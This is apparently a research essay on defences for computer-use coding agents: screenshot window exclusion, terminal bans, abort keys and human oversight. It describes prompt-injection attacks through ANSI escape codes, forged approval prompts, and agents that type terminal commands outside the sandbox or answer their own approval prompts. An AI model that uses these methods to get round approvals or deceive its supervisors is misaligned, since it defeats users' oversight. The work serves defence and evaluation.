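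Claude Code also places fewer restrictions on what the user types. Users can enter shell commands at its prompt, and according to Anthropic's changelog, these run outside the sandbox even in strict mode, "like typing into your own terminal". That makes sense when a person is typing, but it would be unsafe to assume so if the input could be synthetic. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can click in terminals but not type in them.

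There is good experimental evidence that typed commands are dangerous, including the successful terminal attacks in the September 2026 *AgentHijack* study. The more specific concern, that an agent could use a terminal to escape its own harness's rules, rests on OpenAI's stated reason for the restriction, and OpenAI cites no test to support it.

### The agent's own session on the screen

When a person runs an agent from the command line, the terminal window also shows their conversation, including the person's requests, the agent's replies, the commands the agent ran and some of their output. Questions for the person appear there too. When Claude wants to control an app, for example, a prompt in the terminal names the app, lists any extra permissions and lets the person allow or deny the request.

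If a screenshot included the terminal window showing the agent's session, the model would receive that session a second time, as an image without the labels that separate the user's words, the model's words and tool output. A line from a stranger's log that first arrived as tool output would appear again beside the user's real instructions, and only its position and appearance would distinguish it from them.

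Approval prompts exist so that someone other than the agent makes the decision, but a model that sees one might treat it as part of the task and try to answer it. OpenAI also says that Codex can't approve the operating system's security and privacy requests on the user's computer.

Anthropic leaves the session's terminal out of screenshots and says this prevents on-screen prompts from feeding back into the model. It gives this as a reason for the design but doesn't cite a test or an incident. The role confusion that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found makes the concern plausible, though they measured it only on text.

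### When the person and the model see different things

Programs can change the colour of terminal text, move the cursor or clear the screen by including ANSI escape codes in their output. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, quotes a definition of these codes as "in-band signaling", meaning that they travel in the same stream as the text. A terminal therefore has a weakness much like the model's, since it receives instructions and content through one channel.

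These codes have long been a security problem. An appendix to a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference lists a January 2010 advisory about ten web servers, including nginx, that let codes from visitors' requests into their logs. The danger then was to the administrator who displayed the log. When an agent also reads the output, the agent and the person may see different text.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting an agent to outside tools. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* reported that Claude Code 0.2.76 did not filter formatting codes from these tools' descriptions and output. A malicious tool could therefore return text that the terminal hid from the user but the model still received in full.

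In the demonstration, Claude answered an ordinary question by recommending that the user download software from a server named only in the hidden text. The researchers also described ways to overwrite or clear text before the user could read it, and links whose visible address differs from their destination. They tested one version of one agent and gave no success rate, so the work shows that the deception is possible but gives little indication of how often it would succeed. The deception also requires the user to have connected a malicious tool.

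This deception depends on the model receiving the terminal's output as text. A screenshot would show the same display the person sees, generally without the invisible text. Hidden code in web pages has the same limitation.

Escape sequences are easier to deal with than injected instructions written in ordinary language. According to Trail of Bits, every escape sequence that modern terminals recognise starts with the same byte, so a harness can disable them all by replacing that byte before displaying the text. This makes hidden instructions visible to the user, although the model may still follow them.

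### Misleading approval prompts

An attacker may also use the agent to deceive the person meant to supervise it. Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025) covered the first report of such an attack that September. Researchers at Checkmarx, a software security company, had used planted text to make Claude Code present a dangerous action as a safe one. The user saw what looked like a routine request and approved it, and the attacker's command ran.

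Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, a later analysis, explains how the approval prompt can mislead users. The prompt contains the real command, but the dangerous part can be outside the visible area of the terminal. The attacker can also influence the one-line description of the command's purpose. In the demonstration, the approved command only opened a calculator, but it could have opened any program.

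Checkmarx argues that terminals make this easier because they have few ways to set a prompt apart from the text around it. In the Claude Code version shown, only a thin border separated the two. Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which runs in a panel of the VS Code editor, separated them more clearly. Checkmarx found a different flaw in how that panel handled formatting, but the injected formatting took effect only after the user had answered, so it didn't make the prompt itself misleading.

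Anthropic and Microsoft didn't treat these findings as vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledged two reports in August 2025 and classified them as informative, outside its threat model at the time. Microsoft closed its case that November without a fix, saying the behaviour required several unusual steps by the user and didn't occur reliably. Checkmarx didn't measure how many people would approve a misleading prompt, so there is no success rate for the part of the attack that depends on the user.

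### Fixes and new flaws in 2026

Anthropic has since closed some of the gaps between what Claude Code displays and what it does. Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026), a summary from the Anthropic reseller Classmethod, lists two security fixes from 6 August. Before the fixes, part of a carefully constructed command could go undetected by Claude Code's automatic permission checks, and tabs or invisible characters could hide part of a command from the person reading the approval prompt. Checkmarx had reported a problem much like the second one a year earlier, although its method used ordinary visible text.

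On 26 August, according to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code began displaying certain suspicious links as plain text, including any whose destination contains a control character. The same release made text from plugin marketplaces safe to display. Since 30 October, users reviewing recently blocked actions have been unable to approve any they can't read in full, even if only because the terminal window is too short. These changes cover approvals, links and plugin text, whereas Trail of Bits had tested the descriptions and output of connected tools.

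A similar flaw affected the open-source agent OpenClaw from version 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24, according to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. The title of an untrusted tool could carry formatting codes into OpenClaw's approval prompts and change what the user saw.

Mondoo's *CVE 2026 47090* describes another flaw, in Claude HUD, where codes in a folder name or the address of a code branch could produce forged prompts in the terminal. Claude HUD's developers have fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 2.4 out of 10. Both entries describe what an attacker could have done and don't report that anyone was harmed.

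## Keeping terminals out of the model's view or reach

Besides cleaning up what a terminal displays, a developer can limit what the agent can see or do there. Anthropic partly limits both, while OpenAI bans Codex from terminal apps altogether.

### What Claude Code does during a task

Suppose a user has a chat program, a browser and a terminal open on a Mac. In the terminal, they ask Claude Code to check that the reminder button works in a calendar app they are building. Screen control is off by default, so they must already have enabled it for this project. According to Anthropic, a prompt then appears in the terminal that names the calendar app and gives the number of other apps Claude Code will hide. If the task needs several apps, one prompt can cover them all. The approval lasts for the rest of the session.

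Once the user agrees, Claude Code hides the chat program and the browser. The terminal stays on the screen so that the user can follow the session, but Claude's screenshots show the calendar app without the terminal. The hidden apps return when Claude finishes its turn or the user stops it with the abort key. Only one session can control the computer at a time, and it keeps that control until it exits, even if the task is done.

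Hiding an app removes its windows from both the user's and Claude's view, but the user can still see an excluded window and use it to supervise Claude.

The desktop version of Claude Code works similarly but has a few more settings. Users can list apps that Claude Code should always refuse, which the command-line version doesn't yet allow. Approvals expire after 30 minutes in sessions started through Dispatch, Anthropic's assistant for delegating tasks from a phone.

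Hiding apps is inconvenient for users who want to keep working, so in Cowork on macOS 15 or later, Claude works in background windows by default, without taking over the pointer or keyboard. Claude asks for permission the first time a task needs the full screen in each session.

### How an operating system leaves a window out

On a Mac, the program that captures the screen controls what the images include. Apple's developer reference page *SCContentFilter* lists filters for capturing a single window, only certain windows or apps, or a whole display without certain windows or apps. The program first gets a list from macOS of everything it can capture, then specifies what to omit. macOS delivers images without those windows, and the person's own display stays the same.

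Apple designed window exclusion for screen sharing. In *Meet ScreenCaptureKit* (2022), an Apple talk for developers, the engineer Ernest Yim gives two reasons to exclude something from a capture. It may contain sensitive information, or it may be the capturing program's own display, which would otherwise be captured again and again, like a mirror facing another mirror. Anthropic's worry about Claude reading its own session is similar to the second reason.

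According to Apple's *Take ScreenCaptureKit to the next level* (2022), excluding an app from a screen capture also excludes any new windows it opens during the capture. But the capture will still include any app the developer forgot to exclude. Apple's example excludes Notification Center along with the capturing app, which would be sensible for an agent too, since a notification can contain a stranger's message.

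A developer can instead list what to include, so that anything new stays out. OpenWork, a product that lets a model operate desktop apps, captures only the window the user has selected. But the agent may then miss something it needs. When a Mac program captures a single window, for example, the image doesn't include pop-ups or other windows from the same app.

Windows has a different mechanism. Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* describes how a program can make one of its windows appear only on the monitor. Since a 2020 version of Windows 10, the program can leave the window out of captures completely. A program can do this only to its own windows, so an agent with its own desktop app could exclude its window, but an agent running inside someone else's terminal program would need that program to apply the setting. The setting would also remove the window from the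 user's own screenshots and video calls.

Microsoft cautions that this is not a security feature and doesn't guarantee to protect the content, since someone could, for example, photograph the screen. That matters less for an agent that sees the screen only through ordinary captures.

Anthropic doesn't specify which mechanism Claude Code uses. The command-line version offers screen control only on macOS, where a program can omit another program's window from its captures. macOS applies this filter only when the capturing program requests it, so the user depends on Claude Code to request the right filter every time. By contrast, the operating system itself enforces the sandbox for shell commands.

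### Seeing, clicking and typing

A window left out of the screenshot is still on the screen, where clicks and keystrokes could reach it. The harness therefore needs separate controls for what the model can see, where it can click and where it can type. Anthropic sets these controls by type of app, and users can't change them.

| Approved app | See | Click and scroll | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and trading platforms | Yes | No | No |
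| Terminals and code editors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everything else | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The prompt shows the level of control before the user approves the app. That level can differ between Anthropic's products, as Claude Code's documentation lists trading platforms as view-only, while Cowork's help page lists them among the apps blocked by default.

Anthropic describes the limits on browsers and terminals as a way to steer Claude towards better tools, such as its Chrome extension for web pages and its command tool for the shell. The limits also help security, because shell commands then stay within the harness's approval rules and any sandbox.

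View-only access offers limited protection from prompt injection. Claude can't click anything in a view-only browser, which reduces the harm it can do there, but it can still read an instruction on a page and follow it in an app that it fully controls.

The shell-access warning covers terminals and code editors even though Claude can't type in them. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but code editors usually have buttons that run programs, so clicks may be enough to do damage. Finder and System Settings also have warnings, but they fall under "everything else" in the table, so a user who approves them gives Claude full control. Claude needs approval for Finder even to click the desktop or the Dock, so a user could approve it for a minor reason and give Claude the ability to read or change any file.

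### Codex's ban on terminals

OpenAI lets Codex see and act only in apps the user has allowed, and bans it from operating terminals or Codex itself even if the user wants to allow it. The terminal ban is meant to stop Codex from typing commands that bypass its sandbox and approval rules. The ban on operating Codex itself is presumably meant to stop the agent from changing its own settings or answering its own approval prompts. OpenWork has a similar ban, which also covers system permission settings.

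OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether a code editor with a built-in terminal counts as a terminal app. It is also unclear how far the ban extends beyond Codex. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, a guide to the ChatGPT desktop app, explains how to choose which apps ChatGPT can use but doesn't mention terminals.

For apps that aren't banned, Codex's approvals can last longer than Claude's. If a user chooses "Always allow", Codex won't ask about that app in future tasks. This saves time, but approval given for one harmless task also applies to later ones, when the app may contain very different content.

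According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an organisation's administrators can block every app by default and allow only the ones they list. If two rules conflict, the block applies, and employees can't override it. Administrators can also prevent employees from saving permanent approvals. On Windows, a rule for an ordinary program checks its verified publisher and product details, because a filename alone isn't enough to identify it. Claude's screen control isn't available on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans.

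### Hiding or forbidding

Excluding a window from screenshots prevents the model from reading it that way, but doesn't prevent the agent from running a harmful command. A ban on typing stops the agent from entering commands in a terminal window, where the model may still read injected instructions.

Both have the advantage that they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Codex's ban doesn't depend on the user's judgement either, whereas Claude Code asks the user whether to allow a terminal, and the user may approve it because they're in a hurry or don't understand the warning.

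A ban on typing in terminals takes little away from a coding agent, which can already run commands through its own tool, so the case for it is strong even without a test. A complete ban is more limiting, because someone building a program that runs in a terminal might want the agent to look at the program's menus and click through them. Claude can do this once the user approves the terminal, while Codex has to test the program in some other way.

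Also keeping other terminals out of view blocks one way for a stranger's text to reach the model. The benefit is harder to judge, because a coding agent often reads the same logs and files through its command tool.

### Which text exclusion keeps out

The table below shows how window exclusion, as Claude Code uses it, applies to the main sources of text. The user is assumed to have approved the app in every row except the first and third, which involve no app approval.

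| Source of text | How it could reach Claude | Does window exclusion keep it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The terminal showing Claude's session | Screenshot | Yes |
| Another terminal | Screenshot | No |
| Output of a command Claude runs | Text from the command tool | No |
| A web page | Screenshot, or text from a browser tool | No |
| A document | Screenshot, or text if Claude reads the file | No |

Claude Code hides the other terminal, the browser or the document's app if the user hasn't approved it, which keeps it out of screenshots. But Claude may still be able to read the same document or web page as text through another tool.

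In the earlier example of the shop's error log, Claude reads the visitor's words as text when it runs a command to print the log. Some of that output may also appear in the terminal. Excluding the terminal from screenshots stops Claude from reading the words again there, but it doesn't stop Claude from reading them in the command's output.

Exclusion is more useful for text that Claude wouldn't otherwise receive. The session's terminal can contain approval prompts meant only for the user, and it may still show output from commands the user ran before starting Claude Code.

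The table leaves unclear what happens when a user has two windows open in the same terminal program and Claude's session is in only one of them. Apple's filters can exclude either a single window or the whole app, and Anthropic doesn't specify which it excludes.

### Effects through allowed apps

App approvals don't prevent an action in an allowed app from affecting a blocked one, as in Anthropic's example of the email link that opens in Chrome. If the harness keeps the Chrome window out of view, Claude never reads the page, but the browser still loads it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, point out that a malicious page can cause harm just by loading. Hiding the page from the model wouldn't prevent that harm.

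App-by-app approval is also weak against harm that builds up over several steps. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a series of actions that together let an attacker run code inside a hardened container, though a filter that checked each action separately wouldn't have flagged any of them. The survey doesn't test app approvals, but they have a similar weakness because they control which apps an agent can use, not what it achieves by using them together.

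Indirect changes can be hard to notice afterwards. OpenAI warns that changes Codex makes through desktop apps may not appear in its review pane until they are saved to disk and the project is tracking them. A user who checks only that pane could miss a change in another app's settings.

Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files and apps before a task, and not to rely on Claude's training instead of blocking access. Closing an app is sensible, but a click elsewhere may reopen it.

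### Tests of related defences

No published test appears to compare the same agent with and without window exclusion. The November 2026 pop-up benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers defences that warn the model, detect malicious content or block an action, but none that remove a window from the model's view.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, the tested defence most similar to window exclusion. This research system uses two models. The main model chooses every action but sees only the parts of the screen that the system marks as trusted, with everything else blacked out. A second model sees the whole screen and answers the main model's questions, but it can't act. Its answers must fit a requested type, such as a date or an email address. The main model can't read an answer or use it in a consequential action until the system has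 checked it against a trusted source, such as the user's contact list.

SA-CUA keeps a terminal visible until someone runs a command that could print text the user didn't write, such as one that displays a downloaded file. From then on, it blacks out the terminal. The main model can still type there but can't click, while in other blacked-out areas it can do neither.

This is almost the opposite of Claude Code's rule for approved terminals, which lets Claude look and click but not type. SA-CUA can allow typing because its main model shouldn't have read any untrusted text that could influence what it types. Claude Code can't assume the same of Claude, which reads command output directly.

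Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent, using the same two main models. Some attacks presented a harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, and others replaced a value the agent needed, such as an email address or a download link. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded. There were three attempts per task for Qwen3.8-27B and one for GPT-5.6-Luna.

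| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B, unprotected | Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA | GPT-5.6-Luna, unprotected | GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, harmful extra step (65 tasks) | 46.2% | 0% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Attack success, replaced value (78 tasks) | 43.6% | 0% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary desktop tasks completed (36 tasks) | 58.3% | 30.6% | 58.3% | 38.9% |
| Ordinary web tasks completed (99 tasks) | 90.9% | 50.5% | 91.9% | 49.5% |

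SA-CUA stopped every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it also used 7.5 times as many tokens in successful runs, or 4.2 times after allowing for cached input. Much of the lost usefulness comes from tasks that require the agent to act on information it can't verify, such as a seller's description of a laptop.

These results are for the complete system, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from blacking out parts of the screen. The attacks arrived through forum posts, shared files, chat messages, code repositories and emails, and none depended on the agent seeing its own session in a terminal.

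Nikolić and colleagues tested a similar approach for web pages. Their system replaces untrusted parts of a page, such as comments and reviews, with labelled boxes. A separate model can read the hidden content but can return only limited kinds of answer, such as a number or a date. None of the injected instructions in their security test succeeded.

The drawbacks were much smaller than in SA-CUA. On ten purpose-built websites, where the researchers had labelled every untrusted element, agents completed about as many tasks as before and cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much to run. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page. On a working copy of GitLab, a code-sharing site, agents couldn't do tasks that required reading a stranger's actual words unless the user approved the text first.

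Deciding what to hide is the hard part. Seip and colleagues compared the two approaches on web pages without labels from the site's owner. Nikolić and colleagues' method, which hides whatever a model identifies as untrusted, left 36.7% or 44.1% of the untrusted free-text elements visible, depending on the model. SA-CUA, which hides everything by default, left none visible but also hid 56.3% or 76.9% of the trusted elements. Nikolić and colleagues had reported much better results on three well-known sites, where their method missed at most 8.5% of the groups of untrusted elements, but they did not count individual elements.

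Claude Code mostly avoids this problem by excluding its own terminal. The harness only has to identify the window that contains its session, not judge which text on the screen is trustworthy. Hiding that window also loses little, because Claude already has the conversation as text. The results for the two research systems therefore probably overstate both the benefits and the drawbacks of excluding the session's terminal.

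Hiding content also helps protect privacy. In *CAPED*, Shen and Xu (2026) tested a system that masks private information in phone screenshots before sending them to a model, unless the task requires that information. It reduced a weighted measure of leaked information from 0.766 to 0.268 in successful tasks, though a broader test found that it made the agent somewhat less useful. They did not measure resistance to prompt injection.

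### What follows from the design alone

If Claude Code excludes the right window from every screenshot, nothing in that window can reach the model that way, however persuasive the text. This follows from how the capture works, so confirming it doesn't require testing the model. A test could still reveal implementation mistakes, such as a window that appears briefly before the filter takes effect.

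It is unclear how much excluding the terminal reduces successful attacks. The reduction is probably small when the terminal only repeats command output that Claude has already read. It could be larger when the window contains approval prompts or old output that Claude hasn't seen. Hiding other apps may well prevent more attacks than excluding the terminal, because it removes text written by many more people.

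A fairly simple experiment could test window exclusion directly. Researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with and without the session's terminal in the screenshots, planting the same text in the terminal each time. They would need to measure how often the agent followed the planted text and how often it tried to answer its own approval prompts. In some trials, the planted text would have to appear only in the terminal window, because otherwise the agent could read it in the command output and the exclusion would seem to make no difference.

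## Abort keys and who can press them

Window exclusion keeps one source of text away from the model, but an injected instruction can still arrive in a web page, a document or command output. If the agent follows it, the person at the computer may be the last safeguard. An abort key lets that person stop the agent without first finding the right window.

### What Esc does in Claude Code

In the earlier example, the user asked Claude Code to check the reminder button in a calendar app. The first time Claude uses the computer in each turn, a macOS notification appears with the text "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop." According to Anthropic, Esc works in every application, so the user can press it while the calendar app is in front. Claude then stops, the hidden apps return and the user regains control, but the session stays open. If nobody interrupts, a second notification appears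 when Claude has finished.

Anthropic describes the Esc key press as "consumed", meaning that no application receives it. The company says an injected instruction could otherwise use Esc to dismiss a dialog box.

In most programs, Esc also means "cancel". Suppose a backup program shows a warning that the last three backups have failed, and pressing Esc closes it. If injected text led Claude to press Esc and the keypress reached the backup program, the warning could disappear before the user had read it. When Claude Code consumes the keypress, the backup program never receives it and the warning stays on the screen.

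This also helps when the person presses the key. Someone who hits Esc in a hurry wants to stop the agent, not answer a question on the screen. If the keypress also reached the backup program, the user would stop Claude but lose the warning.

Esc also has ordinary uses, such as leaving full-screen mode or closing a menu. If Claude Code consumes Claude's own Esc presses, as Anthropic's reason implies, Claude can't use the key for these. A user who presses Esc out of habit will also stop the task.

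### What the documentation leaves open

Anthropic doesn't specify whether an Esc press generated by Claude would stop Claude or be discarded by Claude Code. Either outcome would protect the dialog. Anthropic also doesn't explain how Claude Code intercepts the key, or whether and how it distinguishes Claude's presses from the user's.

Anthropic says that Esc aborts the current action immediately, but gives no figure for the delay. The model can request several actions in one reply, and the documentation doesn't cover what happens to the rest after an abort. Claude Code presumably drops them, since Anthropic says that Claude "stops". It is also unclear what happens to a shell command already running when the user presses Esc.

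The desktop version of Claude Code uses the same software for screen control. Anthropic doesn't list the abort key among the differences between the versions, which suggests Esc works there too. For Cowork, Anthropic says only that the user can stop Claude at any point and doesn't name a key.

None of these omissions is evidence of a flaw, but they limit what anyone can conclude about the key without testing it.

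### Telling a person's key press from a synthetic one

When someone presses a key on a Mac, the keyboard's driver creates an event and puts it in a queue. According to Apple's *CGEvent*, a system process called the window server then converts the event and sends it to the intended program. Programs can also create key presses and post them into the same stream, so an application receives much the same kind of event whether a person or a program produced it.

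A program can inspect this stream through an event tap, a filter that macOS runs input through before sending it to the application in front. Some taps only listen, but according to Apple's *CGEventTapCallBack*, an active filter can pass an event on, replace it or delete it. Deleting an Esc press would have the effect Anthropic describes, though Anthropic doesn't say that Claude Code uses an event tap.

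Apple designed event taps for assistive technology. Apple's *Quartz Event Services* gives the example of a program for someone with a language impairment, which collects the person's keystrokes, reads each word back, and posts the word to the application once the person accepts it. Synthetic input is therefore sometimes what a person meant to type, and a harness that ignored every synthetic Esc press might ignore a user who depends on such software.

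macOS does keep some information about where an event came from. Apple's *CGEventField* lists a field for the process that created the event and another for its source state. The source state refers to a table of which keys and buttons are down. As Apple's *CGEventSourceStateID* describes, macOS has one such table for hardware and another that combines all the sources in the user's login session. If Esc is down in the combined table but not in the hardware table, software probably pressed it. Apple doesn't present any of this as proof that a person was at the keyboard.

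Windows marks synthetic key presses more explicitly. A program can install a keyboard hook, a function that Windows calls for each key event before passing it on. Each event carries a set of flags, and Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* defines two for injected input. One depends on the integrity level of the sending program, which is roughly how far Windows trusts that program.

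| Source of the key press | Bit 4 (injected) | Bit 1 (injected from a lower integrity level) |
|---|---|---|
| The keyboard | 0 | 0 |
| Software at a lower integrity level | 1 | 1 |
| Other software | 1 | 0 |

The hook can also stop the event from going further, according to Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc callback function*. On Windows, a harness could therefore use one hook to check whether an Esc press was synthetic and to block it from reaching any application.

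The harness may not need these markings for the agent's own key presses. It generates those presses itself, so it can reject a request for Esc before creating the event. The operating system's markings matter more for input from other programs.

### Keys that are safe to imitate

Windows reserves Ctrl+Alt+Delete so that other programs can't take it over. Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon* explains that Winlogon, the part of Windows that handles signing in, registers the combination when it starts, before any other application can hook it. When someone presses it, Winlogon switches to its own desktop, separate from the one where applications run. Security engineers call such a combination a secure attention key.

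Microsoft's *Interactive logon* says that requiring Ctrl+Alt+Delete at logon gives users a "trusted path" for entering their password, and that skipping it exposes them to attacks that try to intercept the password. Administrators can turn the requirement off, an option Microsoft added to help people with certain physical impairments, who may find it hard to press three keys at once.

An abort key needs only part of this protection. The table compares the effects of software imitating a key press with those of software intercepting a real one.

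| Purpose of the key | Software imitates the press | Software intercepts the person's press |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the sign-in screen | The real sign-in screen appears | The person may type a password into a false one |
| Approve an agent's action | The action goes ahead without the person's consent | The action waits |
| Stop the agent | The agent stops early | The agent carries on |

A key that approves actions must be one the agent can't imitate, because otherwise an injected instruction could lead the agent to approve its own request. Imitation is acceptable for a key that only stops the agent, as long as the person's press always gets through. An abort key needs that guarantee more than any other part of the Ctrl+Alt+Delete design.

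Synthetic presses of the abort key are tolerable if the abort mechanism consumes them, so that no application receives them. An injected instruction that triggers one can then do no more than interrupt the task. If a synthetic Esc also reached a backup program showing a warning, it would dismiss the warning as well as stop the agent.

An interruption can still do some harm. Attackers sometimes only want to stop the agent, as with the false error messages described earlier, and a task that stops halfway may leave files disorganised. But the user can see that the agent has stopped and start it again, whereas a false approval may go unnoticed.

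### Other ways to stop an agent

Claude Code users can also press Ctrl+C in the terminal. This has the same effect as Esc but takes longer, because the user has to bring the terminal to the front first. The terminal does stay visible while Claude works. Claude shouldn't be able to press Ctrl+C there, because Anthropic doesn't let it type in terminals.

OpenAI tells Codex users that they can stop the task or take over the computer at any time, and advises them to cancel if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window. Its guide doesn't name an abort key or mention whether applications receive the keys a user presses after taking over.

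Codex has a more unusual control for locked Macs. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026), OpenAI announced in May that users could send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate apps on a locked Mac. A picture with the announcement showed an on-screen message inviting anyone at the Mac to press a key or click to unlock it.

According to OpenAI's guide, local input interrupts Codex. If the user has enabled the feature, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac during a task, covers every display and blocks local use. It locks the Mac again if it detects input from the keyboard or pointing device, so any key is in effect an abort key, at least for the apps that Codex was operating. Codex then won't unlock the Mac automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand.

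This control works only if Codex can distinguish a person's local input from its own synthetic clicks and keystrokes. Otherwise, it would lock itself out at its first click. OpenAI doesn't explain how Codex tells the two kinds of input apart. The safeguard seems designed mainly to keep a passer-by from using the unlocked desktop. Because Codex covers the displays, someone sitting at the Mac can interrupt it but can't see whether it is doing anything wrong.

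*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people tend to avoid emergency stops and let the process run because starting again is a nuisance. It proposes an intervention button that interrupts the system only briefly, so that either the person or the system can resume the work at once. Claude Code's Esc key falls between the emergency stop and this button. Anthropic doesn't describe any automatic resumption, but the session remains open, so the user should lose little more than the unfinished action.

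### What researchers have tested

There appear to be no published tests of abort keys for computer-use agents. Anthropic reports no measurements for the Esc key, and the academic work on interrupting agents is mostly about something other than abort keys.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), for example, tests "interruptible" web agents, but the interruption is a new instruction that changes the task. The benchmark measures how quickly the agent adapts:

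SR(k) = (1/N) Σ I[τ_i ≤ k]

N is the number of runs, and τ_i is the number of actions the agent takes after the interruption to complete the revised task in run i. The indicator I is 1 if τ_i is at most k and 0 otherwise, so SR(k) is the share of runs that succeed within k actions of the interruption.

A high score requires the model to read the new instruction and act on it. An abort key should work even if the model would ignore the person, because the harness can stop carrying out the model's requests. The equivalent measure would be how many actions the harness carries out after the key is pressed, which should be zero or close to it.

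*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) comes closer to studying when people step in. It counts how often users take control from a web agent, compares how many steps the person and the agent each take, and records whether the person hands control back. These measures suit ordinary collaboration, in which a user may take over just because they'd rather choose something themselves.

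Most injection benchmarks don't include a person supervising the agent. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao and colleagues assume that the agent is unsupervised, so their success rates apply only to that case. They acknowledge that real users might see the malicious message and intervene. Liao and colleagues tested Operator with a hypothetical user who either stopped every attack that Operator flagged or approved everything. Real users would presumably fall somewhere between the two.

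An abort key helps only if someone is watching, notices the problem, and stops the agent before it does something they can't undo.

### Is anyone watching?

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. An abort key gives a person some control and lets them intervene faster, but it doesn't help them observe what the system is doing.

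Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversaw their agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. An abort key is useful mainly to those who monitor in real time.

According to Anthropic usage data reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The experienced users also let Claude take more actions without individual approval, so they seem to have moved from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong. The figures cover all interactive use of Claude Code, where people often interrupt to give feedback, so they don't show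 how many interruptions prevented harm.

Other users look away while the agent works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running a larger experiment. One gave an agent its instructions, did something else and came back only to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Not having to watch is one of the main reasons to use an agent, so neither was being especially careless.

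### Do people notice?

The largest study of people using hijacked agents suggests that most don't notice the hijacking. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use AI assistants for tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Each person did three of nine tasks, and the researchers had compromised the assistant in every one. In the hiring task, hidden text in a CV changed how the assistant ranked the candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants in neutral terms whether anything had seemed unusual.

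Among people who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The rate was 20.0% among those who saw a reminder beside each of the assistant's replies. A third group had to acknowledge an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious, and their rate was still only 25.0%. Before the experiment, 75.9% of participants had said they often check what AI systems produce.

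Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60, which makes their comparison between warnings less reliable. The assistants worked through a chat window, and some attacks left little for the user to see. The study measured whether people suspected anything, and didn't give them an abort key.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people watching an agent operate a website. The threat was dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked consent box. The 22 participants each did eight tasks themselves and oversaw the agent, Operator, on eight others. They watched recordings that they could pause, and skipped the task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

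When overseeing Operator, participants avoided the manipulation more often in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues report 14 improved tasks, apparently counting the four ties. Avoidance of harmful default settings rose from 33.3% to 80.0%, but avoidance of unnecessary account registration fell from 40.0% to 25.0%. Each percentage comes from only about half the participants.

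The improvement came about because participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't identified the manipulation. This is encouraging for abort keys, because it means a person can stop an attack without understanding it. But participants also became less aware of the rest of the page. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Eight said they switched between reading Operator's written plan and watching its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

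Problems that leave no visible sign are harder to catch. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the visible checks. Participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

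In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but they often tested the wrong thing or misread the result. Skill in Python made a measurable difference, but experience with AI agents did not. Seeing the agent fail may have briefly made people more alert. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

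These were programming mistakes, and participants looked for them after the agent had finished. But a hijacked agent that takes one extra action and then completes the user's task would look similar, because the result the user asked for would be there and seem right.

### Noticing in time

Even an alert person needs time to react. An abort key prevents a particular harm only if

t_notice + t_react < t_harm

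where t_notice is how long the person takes to notice the problem, t_react is how long they then take to press the key, and t_harm is how long the agent takes to do the damage, counted from the first visible sign. An abort key that works everywhere shortens t_react. It does nothing for t_notice, which is probably much longer.

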